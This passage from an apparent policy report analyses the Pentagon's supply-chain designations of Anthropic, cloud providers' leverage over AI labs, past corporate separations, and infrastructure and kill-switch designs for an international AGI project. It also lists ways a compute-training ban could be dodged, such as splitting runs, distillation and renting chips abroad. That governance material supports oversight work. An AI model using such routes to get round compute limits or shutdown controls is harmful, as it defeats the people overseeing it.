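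| Designation under section 3252 of the defense procurement law | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Claude in the department's information systems, whether the department or a contractor put it there | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's post would have affected the cloud companies most. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, the post required them to choose between those sales and any business with Anthropic, including renting it computers, reselling Claude and perhaps buying its shares. Anthropic had no large data centers of its own, so it could have lost nearly all its computing power within days.

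The formal designations did not go that far. Lin found that section 3252 does not let the secretary make contractors stop unrelated business with a company. The designation under the 2018 law also covers only the department's own work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes it as restricting contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work. Amazon therefore cannot build Claude into a system it runs for the military, but it can still train Claude in its data centers, sell it to a bank and own part of Anthropic.

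### How the cloud companies and courts responded

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said in early March that they would keep offering Claude to customers outside the department. Their later actions are better evidence of how they read the order. In April, while the litigation continued, Google and Amazon agreed to invest billions more in Anthropic, and Amazon promised it more computing capacity. Four technology trade groups, whose members include all three companies, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

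The cloud companies had a financial reason to resist a complete ban. The military's main cloud contract, which they share with Oracle, is worth at most $9 billion. By November, Anthropic had promised Amazon alone at least $110 billion. A threat to withhold defense contracts might therefore not persuade a cloud company to drop a large lab. But the federal government also buys cloud services for civilian agencies, and it regulates mergers, chip exports and power lines, so the companies could not safely ignore it.

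Other businesses were more cautious. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. On March 26 Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court, so nobody learned how the cloud companies would have acted if the ban had lasted.

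Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, such as planting malicious code, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The department had continued negotiating after the designation, and one of its officials wrote to Anthropic on March 4 that "we are very close here".

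The challenge to the other designation went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in military procurement during a conflict, as MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for its view that continuing to use Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

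The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law refers to sabotage, but also to anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" to include openly controlling how a product works, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent argued that Congress meant deceptive acts by hostile parties. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the majority's reading could cause ordinary license terms to be treated as security risks.

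The US military could apply the majority's reasoning to a joint international project that let member governments use its models but prohibited certain military uses. The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

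Anthropic also gave uncontradicted evidence in the case that it cannot access, change or shut down a copy of Claude running on the department's systems. It cannot see the military's prompts either, so it could enforce its two restrictions only through the contract. A project that bought Anthropic would have no technical control over those copies and would need the department's agreement to remove them.

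### Were the ties too weak, or was merger law the wrong tool?

The competition decisions can support the view that the ties are too weak to count as control. Google and Amazon had no votes in Anthropic. OpenAI found new suppliers and investors despite Microsoft's influence. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though the three hyperscalers it relied on were all military contractors, so any pressure they may have put on it to give way failed.

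This is a fair reading of Google's position in 2024. It fits the Microsoft case less well, because the CMA found a high degree of influence and still could not act. Merger law does take computing into account, and the CMA stated that an exclusive contract to supply it could give a cloud company material influence or even control. But under merger law, the regulator has to identify a particular moment when influence rises to a new level. Microsoft's influence began when OpenAI was too small to attract attention, and it changed with each new contract.

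Merger law is also poorly suited to limiting the influence a company gains through supply contracts, because its usual remedy is to block or reverse a purchase, which can leave those contracts in place.

In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, while Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify the restriction. The article suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of advanced AI. Amazon did not need a vote in Anthropic to affect the release, because it hosted the model and could take its concerns to the government. Merger law hardly covers this kind of influence. Amazon may also have been right to report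 the problem, since a host that notices a dangerous fault should do so.

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Khan told Axios, as Lichtenberg reported, that Amazon's and Google's stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic partly agrees with her, since it tells investors in its prospectus that its cloud partners have conflicts of interest. The companies had answered the same criticism in 2024. Google and Amazon said that Anthropic was free to use other cloud companies, and Amazon added that it had no seat on Anthropic's board. Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI could and did act independently.

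Those answers deal with control but not with conflicts of interest, which can arise without voting rights. However, Khan's criticism does not show that either company has acted against Anthropic, and the FTC brought no case against the partnerships while she led it. Merger law may be too narrow to cover these ties, but there is also little public evidence that they have caused harm.

European regulators have since turned to the cloud market. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. That November the European Commission began investigating whether their cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest technology platforms. Such rules could make it cheaper for any customer, whoever owns its shares, to move data and combine several clouds. They would help a lab that already had an alternative to its current cloud,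 but would not supply the accelerators it needed there.

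## What do completed separations in other industries show?

The 1984 breakup of AT&T, the American telephone company, made its local subsidiaries independent, and competition in long-distance calls grew. When the Chinese company ByteDance separated from TikTok's US business in 2026, it gave up most of the shares but kept the app's central technology. European electricity and gas companies have given up their transmission networks to different degrees, and studies disagree about whether selling a network does more good than regulating it strictly. Because none of these separations tried to stop the former parent from using the technology, they are better evidence on how to make a lab independent than on how to give a joint project exclusive possession of its models.

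### The Bell System

Before 1984, AT&T provided most local telephone service in the United States through 22 operating companies. It also carried nearly all long-distance calls, made its own equipment and ran Bell Labs, its research arm. Competitors such as MCI could sell long-distance calls only by connecting to AT&T's local lines, and AT&T had a strong incentive to give them poor connections. The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974.

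AT&T settled on January 8, 1982, and spun off the 22 companies as seven regional ones on January 1, 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT and T Divestiture*. AT&T gave up about two-thirds of its assets, as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AT&T Breakup* reported at the time, but kept long-distance service, research and manufacturing. In return, the government let it enter businesses such as computers.

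AT&T's breakup took just under two years after the company agreed to it. AT&T did not need to find a buyer because it could give the new companies' shares to its own shareholders. In the later Google advertising case, the lack of a buyer counted against the government.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) set the rules for dividing AT&T's assets. Each local company had to receive enough facilities, staff, systems and technical information to work without AT&T. Equipment that served both sides went to the local company if its main use was local. The two sides could not own anything jointly, but either could lease from the other. For example, if a switching center used 60% of its capacity for local calls and 40% for long-distance calls, the local company would own it and AT&T could lease the capacity it needed.

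This rule would work poorly for some of what DeepMind shares with Google. Search and YouTube probably use Google's storage software far more than DeepMind does, so Google would keep it, even if DeepMind could not train a model without it. DeepMind would have to rely on the other part of the order, which entitled each new company to whatever it needed to operate on its own.

The court also required most of the local companies to start with debt of about 45% of their capital, on terms typical of AT&T's own borrowing. Without this requirement, AT&T could have made them legally independent but too indebted to invest. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent would be a limit on the take-or-pay commitments it keeps after separation.

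Bell Labs was difficult to divide because its researchers worked for the whole Bell System. AT&T kept it, but several thousand people, many of them from Bell Labs, moved to a new organization named Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. The seven regional companies owned Bellcore in equal shares, and it set technical standards and wrote software for all of them. The judge, Harold Greene, also made AT&T license its patents to the local companies and give them the Bell name. Bellcore suited its owners while each had its own territory, but they began to compete with one another in the 1990s and sold it in 1997.

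AT&T had to keep supporting the local companies until September 1, 1987. Any of them could order research, manufacturing or other support, and AT&T had to give those orders priority. This transition lasted three years and eight months after the split, longer than the legal separation itself.

The local companies also had to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. Before this "equal access", MCI's customers typically had to dial a long string of extra digits for each call. The court set a timetable:

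- By September 1984, each local company had to begin offering equal access.
- By September 1985, it had to offer equal access through exchanges serving at least a third of its lines.
- By September 1986, every exchange had to provide it on request.

A company could get an exception for old or small exchanges if the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. Until 1991, it had to charge all carriers the same amount per unit of similar traffic, so AT&T could not get a volume discount.

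AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to just over half in 1995, so the breakup achieved its main aim. Equal access probably mattered as much as the change of owner, because bad connections from an independent local company would have held MCI back just as much. Local service remained a monopoly in each region, according to RCR Wireless News' *The 1983 breakup of the Bell System*. Congress replaced the court's rules in 1996. In 2005 SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought AT&T and took its name.

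### TikTok

TikTok chooses videos for each user with a recommendation algorithm that ByteDance developed. American officials feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over data about Americans or change which videos they saw. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, with one possible extension of up to 90 days.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) quotes the two conditions that TikTok's sale had to meet. The app could no longer be under a foreign adversary's control, and the US business could not have any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperating on running the recommendation algorithm or agreeing to share data.

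ByteDance missed the January 19, 2025 deadline to sell TikTok's US business. President Trump granted five extensions and told the attorney general not to enforce the law, according to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026). The motion is part of a lawsuit over the deal by two shareholders in TikTok's competitors and a former ByteDance employee. The sale closed on January 22, 2026, 638 days after the law took effect, although the law allowed 360 at most. The maximum penalty was about $850 billion, or $5,000 for each of 170 million users, but it gave companies little reason to comply once the president had said that nobody would have to pay. A joint project that relied on one member government to enforce a separation would run the same risk that the government might choose not to enforce it.

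A joint venture now runs TikTok in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the UAE-backed investment company MGX each hold 15%, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake at which the law would have treated the venture as foreign-controlled.

Fortune (2025) reported from a company memo that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to receive another 30.1% of the venture. ByteDance and groups with a stake in it would then own half of the venture. Several of these groups are American, but they would profit from ByteDance's success as well as the venture's.

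The two sides divided the business as follows:

| Part of the business | Arrangement since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| US user data | The joint venture controls it and stores it in Oracle's cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it; the joint venture licenses it and retrains it on US data |
| Source code | The joint venture reviews it with Oracle's help |
| Content moderation | The joint venture decides |
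| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | ByteDance's US subsidiaries run them |
| Connection to TikTok in other countries | ByteDance's US subsidiaries manage it |
| Board | Seven directors, including the chief executive of TikTok's global business |

ByteDance also kept some of the American staff, who moved to a company named TT Commerce & Global Services, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations*.

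Separating the infrastructure was relatively easy because Oracle already stored American users' data before the sale. But Oracle now hosts the app, checks its code and owns part of the venture, so reporting a serious fault in the code could lower the value of its own stake. The venture also depends on Oracle's machines. According to the petition, it blamed technical problems in January 2026 on an outage at one of Oracle's data centers.

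### Did ByteDance really let go?

The government's fullest defense of the deal comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In July 2026 the office concluded that federal employees could use TikTok on their work devices despite a 2022 ban, because the joint venture works independently of ByteDance, has a mostly American board and is retraining the algorithm. ByteDance's systems and staff may not directly access the protected American data, and outside experts audit the venture's security. The office read the ban's phrase "owned by ByteDance" to mean that ByteDance had a controlling stake. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the instructions that had kept TikTok off government devices.

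Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridicules this reading of "owned". The reading is less strange than it sounds, since the 2024 law also allows small stakes. The opinion's evidence is weaker than its reading of the word. The office took its facts about the venture's independence from a letter by the venture's general counsel. It also argued that retraining makes the app no longer ByteDance's work, but retraining changes how an algorithm ranks videos and leaves most of the surrounding code unchanged. The opinion does not mention the license.

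Senator Edward Markey, who opposed the 2024 law, argues that the license is the kind of continuing relationship that Congress prohibited. In a letter to the joint venture, Markey (2026) asked whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would keep supplying updates. The venture could eventually do without ByteDance if it can maintain its own copy, but if it needs the updates, it will have to keep trusting ByteDance's engineers.

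Markey also doubts that anyone can check the code. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines, and Oracle once estimated that a review would take three years. Reviewers would have to read about 1.8 million lines a day while engineers kept changing the code. Even a complete review might not reveal whether a small change in ranking served a commercial or a political purpose. ByteDance could also include a harmful change in an urgent security update, and the venture would have to choose between installing it unread and leaving users exposed. The Justice Department made a similar argument about code review in 2024 while defending the law in court.

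Tech Policy Press also raises the possibility that the license forbids the American company from altering some of the controls built into the algorithm. The companies have not published the license, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

The former employee in the lawsuit, who uses the name John Doe, describes a much closer relationship than the government does. He alleges that the two companies share software, legal staff and human resources staff, and that the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app. American data scientists allegedly run searches for ByteDance employees and send them combined results. This could be true even if the general counsel's letter is accurate, since the letter rules out only direct access by ByteDance.

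Doe's account needs some caution because he lost his job in the restructuring and no court has tested what he says. The petition also points out that Apple's store gives the American app the same identification number as the app in Russia and Pakistan. This argument is weak because the shared number suggests that everyone downloads the same program, but not that it connects to the same servers or uses the same version of the algorithm everywhere. The case was still open in mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The government says the petitioners sued too late and have no right to sue.

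ByteDance's history supports some of the doubts. Fortune (2026) observed that the deal closely resembles a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier. TikTok had already set up a separate American data unit with its own version of the company's messaging system. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that the unit's staff rarely used it because they needed to work with colleagues elsewhere, who could not join, and that they made decisions on the system ByteDance controlled in China instead.

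TikTok told a court in 2024 that moving its code to a new team would take years. Although it was fighting the law and had reason to exaggerate, the eventual deal avoided that move. The deal changed TikTok's ownership, but the operational separation looks partial at best, and licensing the algorithm is hard to reconcile with the law's ban on any cooperation over it. If a joint project accepted similar terms for DeepMind, it would license Gemini from Google.

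### European energy networks

High-voltage lines and gas pipelines carry energy over long distances. A company that owns both the lines and power stations can delay a competitor's connection, or decide not to build a line that would bring in cheaper power from abroad. The European Union tried milder remedies first. It required separate accounts for electricity networks in 1996 and separate legal companies in 2003. In 2007 the European Commission concluded that the conflict of interest remained and proposed separate ownership. France and Germany led the opposition, and a law of 2009 let governments choose from three models:

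| Model | Who owns the network? | Who runs it? | What does the energy company keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ownership | An independent network company | The same company | At most a minority stake without votes or board appointments |
| Independent system operator | The energy company | An independent operator | Ownership and regulated income |
| Independent transmission operator | A subsidiary of the energy company | The same subsidiary | Ownership, dividends and a say over the subsidiary's finances |

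Energy companies could keep ownership only if they already had it in September 2009. Most of the rules took effect in March 2012, just over 15 years after the first attempt.

A single sale could go much faster. In 2008 the German company E.ON offered to sell its high-voltage network to settle an antitrust case, and the Dutch grid company TenneT completed the purchase two years later. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic would probably pass the ownership test because the shares are non-voting. But the test was designed for shareholders and would not cover the two companies' influence as suppliers of computing.

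Few countries chose an independent system operator. In Latvia, a subsidiary of the power company Latvenergo owned the transmission lines until 2020, while a separate state company ran them. Under this model, the operator plans new lines and the owner must pay for them or let somebody else do so. The owner therefore pays for decisions it does not make, which may explain why the model is unpopular.

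France kept its network inside the parent group. The power company EDF owns just over half of RTE, which owns and runs the high-voltage lines. To make such a subsidiary independent, the law regulates its daily work in detail:

- It must have its own staff and equipment, and generally may not buy services from its parent.
- It may not share computer systems or offices with the parent, or use the same outside contractors for its computer systems.
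- Most of its senior managers must have spent the previous three years outside the rest of the group, and must stay out for four years after leaving.
- A compliance officer monitors it, and the regulator can force it to build lines in its investment plan.

These rules are stricter in some ways than the terms of the TikTok deal, even though they allow the parent to own the whole subsidiary. If Doe is right about the shared software and staff, TikTok's American business would violate these rules.

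The evidence on investment is mixed. When the Commission argued for separate ownership in 2007, it reported that independent network companies had reinvested about twice as large a share of their income from congested cross-border lines in new capacity. Michael Pollitt, an economist at Cambridge, reviewed the international evidence a year later and also favored separate ownership. But *Ownership unbundling and investment in electricity markets*, a study of 16 European countries from 1998 to 2008 by Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt, found that separate ownership tended to reduce investment in the industry. Both findings could be correct, because the Commission looked at cross-border lines, while the 16-country study also covered power stations, which may be cheaper to plan together with the network.

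Evidence on prices offers little support for full separation. In *Ownership unbundling of natural gas transmission networks*, Growitsch and Stronzik studied 18 EU countries and found that putting gas pipelines into a separate legal company lowered prices for customers. They found no such effect from separate ownership. Such studies cannot easily isolate the effect of one reform, because countries that sold their networks often opened their markets in other ways at the same time.

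On access, the Commission reported in 2014 that the rules for subsidiaries like RTE generally worked. Its finding is fairly persuasive because it had originally wanted to abolish such arrangements. Strict rules inside a parent company can apparently protect competitors' access to a network if a permanent regulator enforces them. But a leaked training method is far harder for a regulator to detect than a delayed connection.

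### Why an AI lab is a harder case

Telephone exchanges and power lines last for decades, so AT&T could spend most of two years planning its breakup and still hand over exchanges worth having. An AI model can fall behind within months. In the 21 months between the TikTok law and the sale, a frontier lab would probably have replaced its best model several times. But mistakes in dividing the models would matter for less time. A regional telephone company without the right exchanges might have suffered for ten years, whereas a model left with the wrong owner would lose most of its importance in a year or two, as long as the owner had no right to the models that replaced it.

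Google could give a joint project every Gemini model and still keep copies of them all. By contrast, AT&T no longer had an exchange after giving it to Illinois Bell, and E.ON could not keep using the lines it had sold to TenneT. The earlier separations dealt with shared knowledge by letting both sides use it. AT&T licensed its patents to the local companies and went on using them, and ByteDance still runs its algorithm in the rest of the world. Sharing was acceptable at AT&T because the government wanted more competition, as it later did in the Google advertising case. A joint project that wanted a monopoly on the most advanced models would find no precedent in these separations for depriving a former parent of knowledge it already has.

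Equal access to machines would also require the owner to give up more capacity than equal access to local telephone exchanges did. When a customer moved from AT&T to MCI, the calls still went through the same local exchange, so the local company could serve MCI without taking much capacity away from AT&T. AI is more like a congested power line between two countries, where one supplier's electricity uses capacity that another wants and operators often auction that capacity. Accelerators are similarly scarce nearly everywhere, and while a chip is training a separated lab's model, its owner cannot use it to train a competing one.

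## Who would keep the infrastructure under a joint international project?

Cloud companies would probably keep most of the machines at first, because nobody else has enough of them and new sites take years to build. A joint project could still buy the few sites where it trains its most advanced models. Proposals for such projects discuss who should govern the machines, but they rarely mention the owners, lenders and contracts the machines already have.

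### Three designs and what they leave out

Nine countries would found the "Intelsat for AGI" that Forethought proposed in January 2026: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that at least six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

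Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. Suppose each of the nine founders had a 1% chance in any year of trying to shut the project down by mistake or in a quarrel. If any founder could do it alone, the project would have about a 9% chance of a needless shutdown each year. If two had to act together, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance would be about 0.3%. Bostrom suggests a mechanism that could remotely disable AI hardware only if a set number of parties approved. But a founder that feared an American takeover would then need allies to stop one.

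The choice of operator could also weaken the kill switches. Choosing which lab to hire would need two-thirds of the votes, but choosing who runs the data centers is not on Forethought's list of major decisions. It would presumably need only a simple majority, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. If the United States chose an American cloud company, that company's staff would maintain the switches, and the US government could order the staff to disconnect them. The other founders would therefore want their own engineers at every site.

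Forethought does not discuss the labs' existing cloud contracts. If the project hired a lab instead of buying it, the lab would keep its contracts. But a lab that gave up most of its commercial work for the project could not pay its computing bills alone, so the project would probably have to cover them. The project's design would let companies worth more than $1 trillion, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, buy non-voting shares. The project could therefore pay for machines partly in shares, which could make the bills easier to cover and would give a cloud company a reason to want the project to succeed.

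In an August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose splitting each lab in two. The part that develops models and products would become a public research body, similar to the US national laboratories. The part that runs the computers would resemble a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. The proposal applies only if investors give up on the labs, which had not happened when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

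The essay does not mention that OpenAI and Anthropic own few of their computers. A utility made from their computing operations would begin with rental contracts and very little equipment. Anthropic alone had $69.8 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments due in the year after September 2026, more than a third of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages for all research and development. But the plan might be cheaper if both labs had collapsed, which is the situation they have in mind. Many of the companies that rent computers to the labs would then be short of customers, and a government could probably buy good machines at a low price.

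*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a third design, which would leave the American labs where they are. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and equipment but too little to compete alone. These countries would pool their computers and try to bring home leading researchers. Their new organization would inherit no cloud contracts, and the researchers it recruited would leave behind the machines they had been using.

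Abecassis and colleagues would let the partnership rent computing at first, but they want it to rely as little as possible on foreign-owned data centers, even those inside member countries. A Microsoft data center in Germany would therefore be only a temporary solution. They worry that a foreign provider could expose the partnership's data, tamper with its models or cut off its access in a political crisis, though they say better security built into the chips might reduce these risks.

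The plan by Abecassis and colleagues looks small by the standards of late 2026. It relies partly on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The total, about 500,000, is roughly what one gigawatt site can hold. Abecassis and colleagues also expected the leading computing cluster of 2028 to cost about $21 billion. Investors had already agreed in 2026 to lend $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPU racks, although those racks will be at several sites.

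### Five arrangements for the machines

A project that took over a lab could combine several of these arrangements, but each has different weaknesses:

| Arrangement | Continuity of service | Who could interrupt the project | Security of the weights | Delay | Ordinary cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies keep the machines and rent them out | Best, because nothing moves | The cloud company | Depends on the cloud company's staff | None for capacity already in use | Little change |
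| Project buys selected sites | Good if the operating staff stay | Former owner, during the handover | Project controls access | Perhaps 6 to 18 months (a guess) | Some have to move |
| Project builds new sites | Depends on old sites until the new ones open | Landlords of the old sites, at first | Best, because the project designs the site | About 3 years | Compete with the project for chips and power |
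| Separate regulated operator | Good after the transfer | The operator, under a regulator's rules | Depends on the operator's staff | Perhaps 1 to 3 years for new laws and a transfer (a guess) | Share the site under the same rules |
| Lab and parent's infrastructure together | Good for the lab | No outside landlord | Project controls access, but outsiders use the same sites | Quick on paper, years to reorganize | Become the project's customers |

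Continuity of service affects a project's finances as well as its users. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is committed to paying for computing even though its customers can leave at any time. If a badly planned move made Claude unreliable for three months, many customers might leave for good, and the project would still owe the same computing bills.

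The best sites to buy have one main user and their own power connection. A large training site such as Project Rainier would suit the project much better than a data center where thousands of companies keep their records. If the project bought a site with Amazon's Trainium chips, it would still need Amazon's software updates, so the sale would have to include the code or a long support contract. A site with Nvidia chips would make the project dependent on Nvidia, but Nvidia does not rent out most of the machines on which competing labs train.

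Moving ordinary customers to other data centers is difficult. Fortune (2026) reported that large companies and governments choose data centers mainly by location, taking account of energy costs and backup systems. Some must also keep data in a particular country, so a bank in Frankfurt, for example, could not simply switch to equally good machines in Ohio.

The EU's joint supercomputing body is an existing model for building public computers together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a set of national centers under a common coordinator and treats it as proof that governments can provide computing on a large scale. But a frontier project would need to build much faster than governments usually plan to. In June 2026, for example, the European Commission proposed tripling Europe's data center capacity within seven years (Euronews, 2026), which works out to growth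 of about 17% a year.

Electricity is the main cause of delay. In April 2026 the head of a cloud infrastructure company said customers had already claimed all the power available through the end of the year, according to Tech Brew (2026). Forethought suggests that governments, which have powers companies lack, could commission power plants, waive environmental rules and direct electricity to the project's sites. This could cut the three-year estimate considerably, but it would also disadvantage other electricity users and people living nearby.

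A separate operator would need a legal bargain like the one that created American electric utilities. Phenomenal World (2026) explains that private utilities received exclusive territories in return for accepting prices set by state commissions. An AI operator might receive the exclusive right to host frontier training. It would then accept regulated prices, publish its rules for allocating machines when they are scarce, and develop no models of its own. Its staff could still leak the weights, but the company would have less to gain from having the weights than Google or Amazon would.

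The regulator would also need to be independent of the project. Latitude Media notes that a US government with seats on AI companies' boards would help decide how they buy power while also regulating the grid that supplies it. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that a state cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator without strict internal barriers. The nine founders could let each host country regulate its own sites, but the United States would then regulate half of the project's computing.

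Taking the parent's infrastructure along with the lab is realistic mainly for Google, Meta and SpaceX. Of the options, this would leave the parent with the fewest machines for a competing lab. But if the project took all of Google's data centers, an AI project run by governments would also host Search, Gmail and the systems of thousands of businesses. The project could avoid most of this by taking only the sites where DeepMind does most of its work, which would be close to buying selected sites.

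No arrangement removes the host government's power over the project. In June 2026, after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Roytburg (2026) told investors in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the government could shut the company down. The restriction did not depend on who owned the machines. Spreading sites over several countries protects a project better than buying them all in one country, because no single government can then shut them all down.

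### One gigawatt site under each arrangement

Imagine that a cloud company owns and runs a one-gigawatt site in the United States with 500,000 AI chips. A frontier lab uses 70% of the capacity and ordinary customers use the rest. Based on the loans for Anthropic's TPU racks and buildings, the site would cost about $45 billion to build today, with $34 billion going to chips and $11 billion to everything else. Assume that renting the whole site costs $12 billion a year, and that the owner spends $1 billion of that on electricity, repairs and staff.

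A joint project now takes over the lab and needs the same capacity. In the last row, one parent company owns both the lab and the cloud company.

| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Who pays | Who can switch off the project's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company rents it out | Cloud company | Cloud company | Project pays $8.4 billion a year | Cloud company, lawfully only where the contract allows |
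| Project buys the site | Project | Cloud company's staff for two years, then the project's | Project pays up to $45 billion, then $1 billion a year | Founders; the cloud company's staff until they leave |
| Project builds its own site of 700 megawatts | Project | Project or a contractor | Project pays $31.5 billion, plus $25.2 billion in rent for the old site over three years | Cloud company at first, then the founders |
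| Regulated operator takes over the site | Operator | Operator | Project and ordinary customers pay regulated prices | Operator, lawfully only where the regulator allows |
| Project takes the lab and the site from one parent | Project | Staff who move from the parent | Project compensates the parent; ordinary customers pay the project $3.6 billion a year | Founders, who could also switch off the ordinary customers |

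The electricity company and the US government could also cut off the site in every case.

Buying would save little money. If the project bought the site for $45 billion and let the ordinary customers stay, it would save $8.4 billion of rent a year, collect $3.6 billion from the customers and spend $1 billion on running costs. It would recover the price in just over four years, when many of the chips would be nearly obsolete. The stronger reason to buy is control over who enters the building and what replaces the chips. A firm contract would make it hard for a cloud company to take back a rented site in the third year, but in the fifth year the company could install new chips for its own lab and offer the project something worse.

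Regulated prices might not be lower either. If the chips last five years and the buildings twenty, depreciation is about $7.4 billion a year. With an 8% return on $45 billion and running costs, the total is about $12 billion, the same as the assumed market rent. If the chips last only three years, the total rises to $16.5 billion. Utility regulators are used to power lines that last for decades, but here the price would depend on their guess about when new chips will make the current ones useless.

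### Could the cloud company build a rival?

The strongest objection to separation is that it could create a new competitor. A cloud company that loses its lab keeps its data centers, its own researchers and perhaps a license to the lab's models. If the project also moved to other machines, the cloud company in the example would get back 350,000 chips. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for recent chips, together they could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 33 days. Forethought would require the project's approval for any training run above that size.

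SpaceX is both Anthropic's landlord and its competitor. In its May 2026 filing, which Willison quotes, the company reported that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while renting capacity to Anthropic at the same site. Earlier that month, according to another post by Willison, Elon Musk said he was willing to rent out the first Colossus site because SpaceX had already moved its own training to the second. SpaceX therefore already has the buildings, the staff and a working training system, so if Anthropic left, it would mainly gain more chips.

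Part of this danger exists even without separation. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already develop their own models, and Microsoft could keep its license to OpenAI's models after a takeover. Separation would make the danger worse by freeing up machines and removing the profits that a cloud company now makes when its partner succeeds. It might also push researchers out of the lab. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers like civil servants and let those who objected go elsewhere, and a cloud company with idle machines would be an obvious place for them to go.

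### What a training ban would have to cover

Supporters of a joint project can reply that nobody else would be allowed to train a competing model. In Forethought's draft treaty, member countries agree to allow training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations only if the project approves it and inspectors confirm that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A cloud company could therefore ask to train a large weather-prediction model, but it should not get permission to build a rival to Claude.

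The limit is low by current standards. The example site's 500,000 chips could together reach it in 23 days, so labs that rent several gigawatts of computing capacity have probably passed it already. The draft lets the project change the limit, which it would have to do often. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 2029 would achieve as much as a run four times that size in 2027.

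A ban that only counted each training run separately would also be easy to avoid. To stop a former cloud partner, it would have to include:

- All training of the same model over time. Otherwise a company could use 0.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations now and the same amount next year, and call the second run an update.
- The computing that went into the starting model. Without this rule, a company with a license could begin with the lab's weights and add a modest amount of training.
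- Training on answers from the project's models, which can transfer much of their ability at a small part of the original cost.
- Models for internal use, since a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its research.
- Machines that a company rents abroad or through subsidiaries.
- The labs that work for the project, which might otherwise use what they learn there for models of their own.

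Inspectors could concentrate on large sites, because a company with 20,000 chips of the same kind would need about 19 months to reach the limit. Gigawatt sites are easy to find, but checking them is hard because their electricity use does not reveal whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international limits depend on tools that are not yet good enough, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a company has followed training rules. Until such tools work, inspectors would need staff inside the data centers and access to the companies' records.

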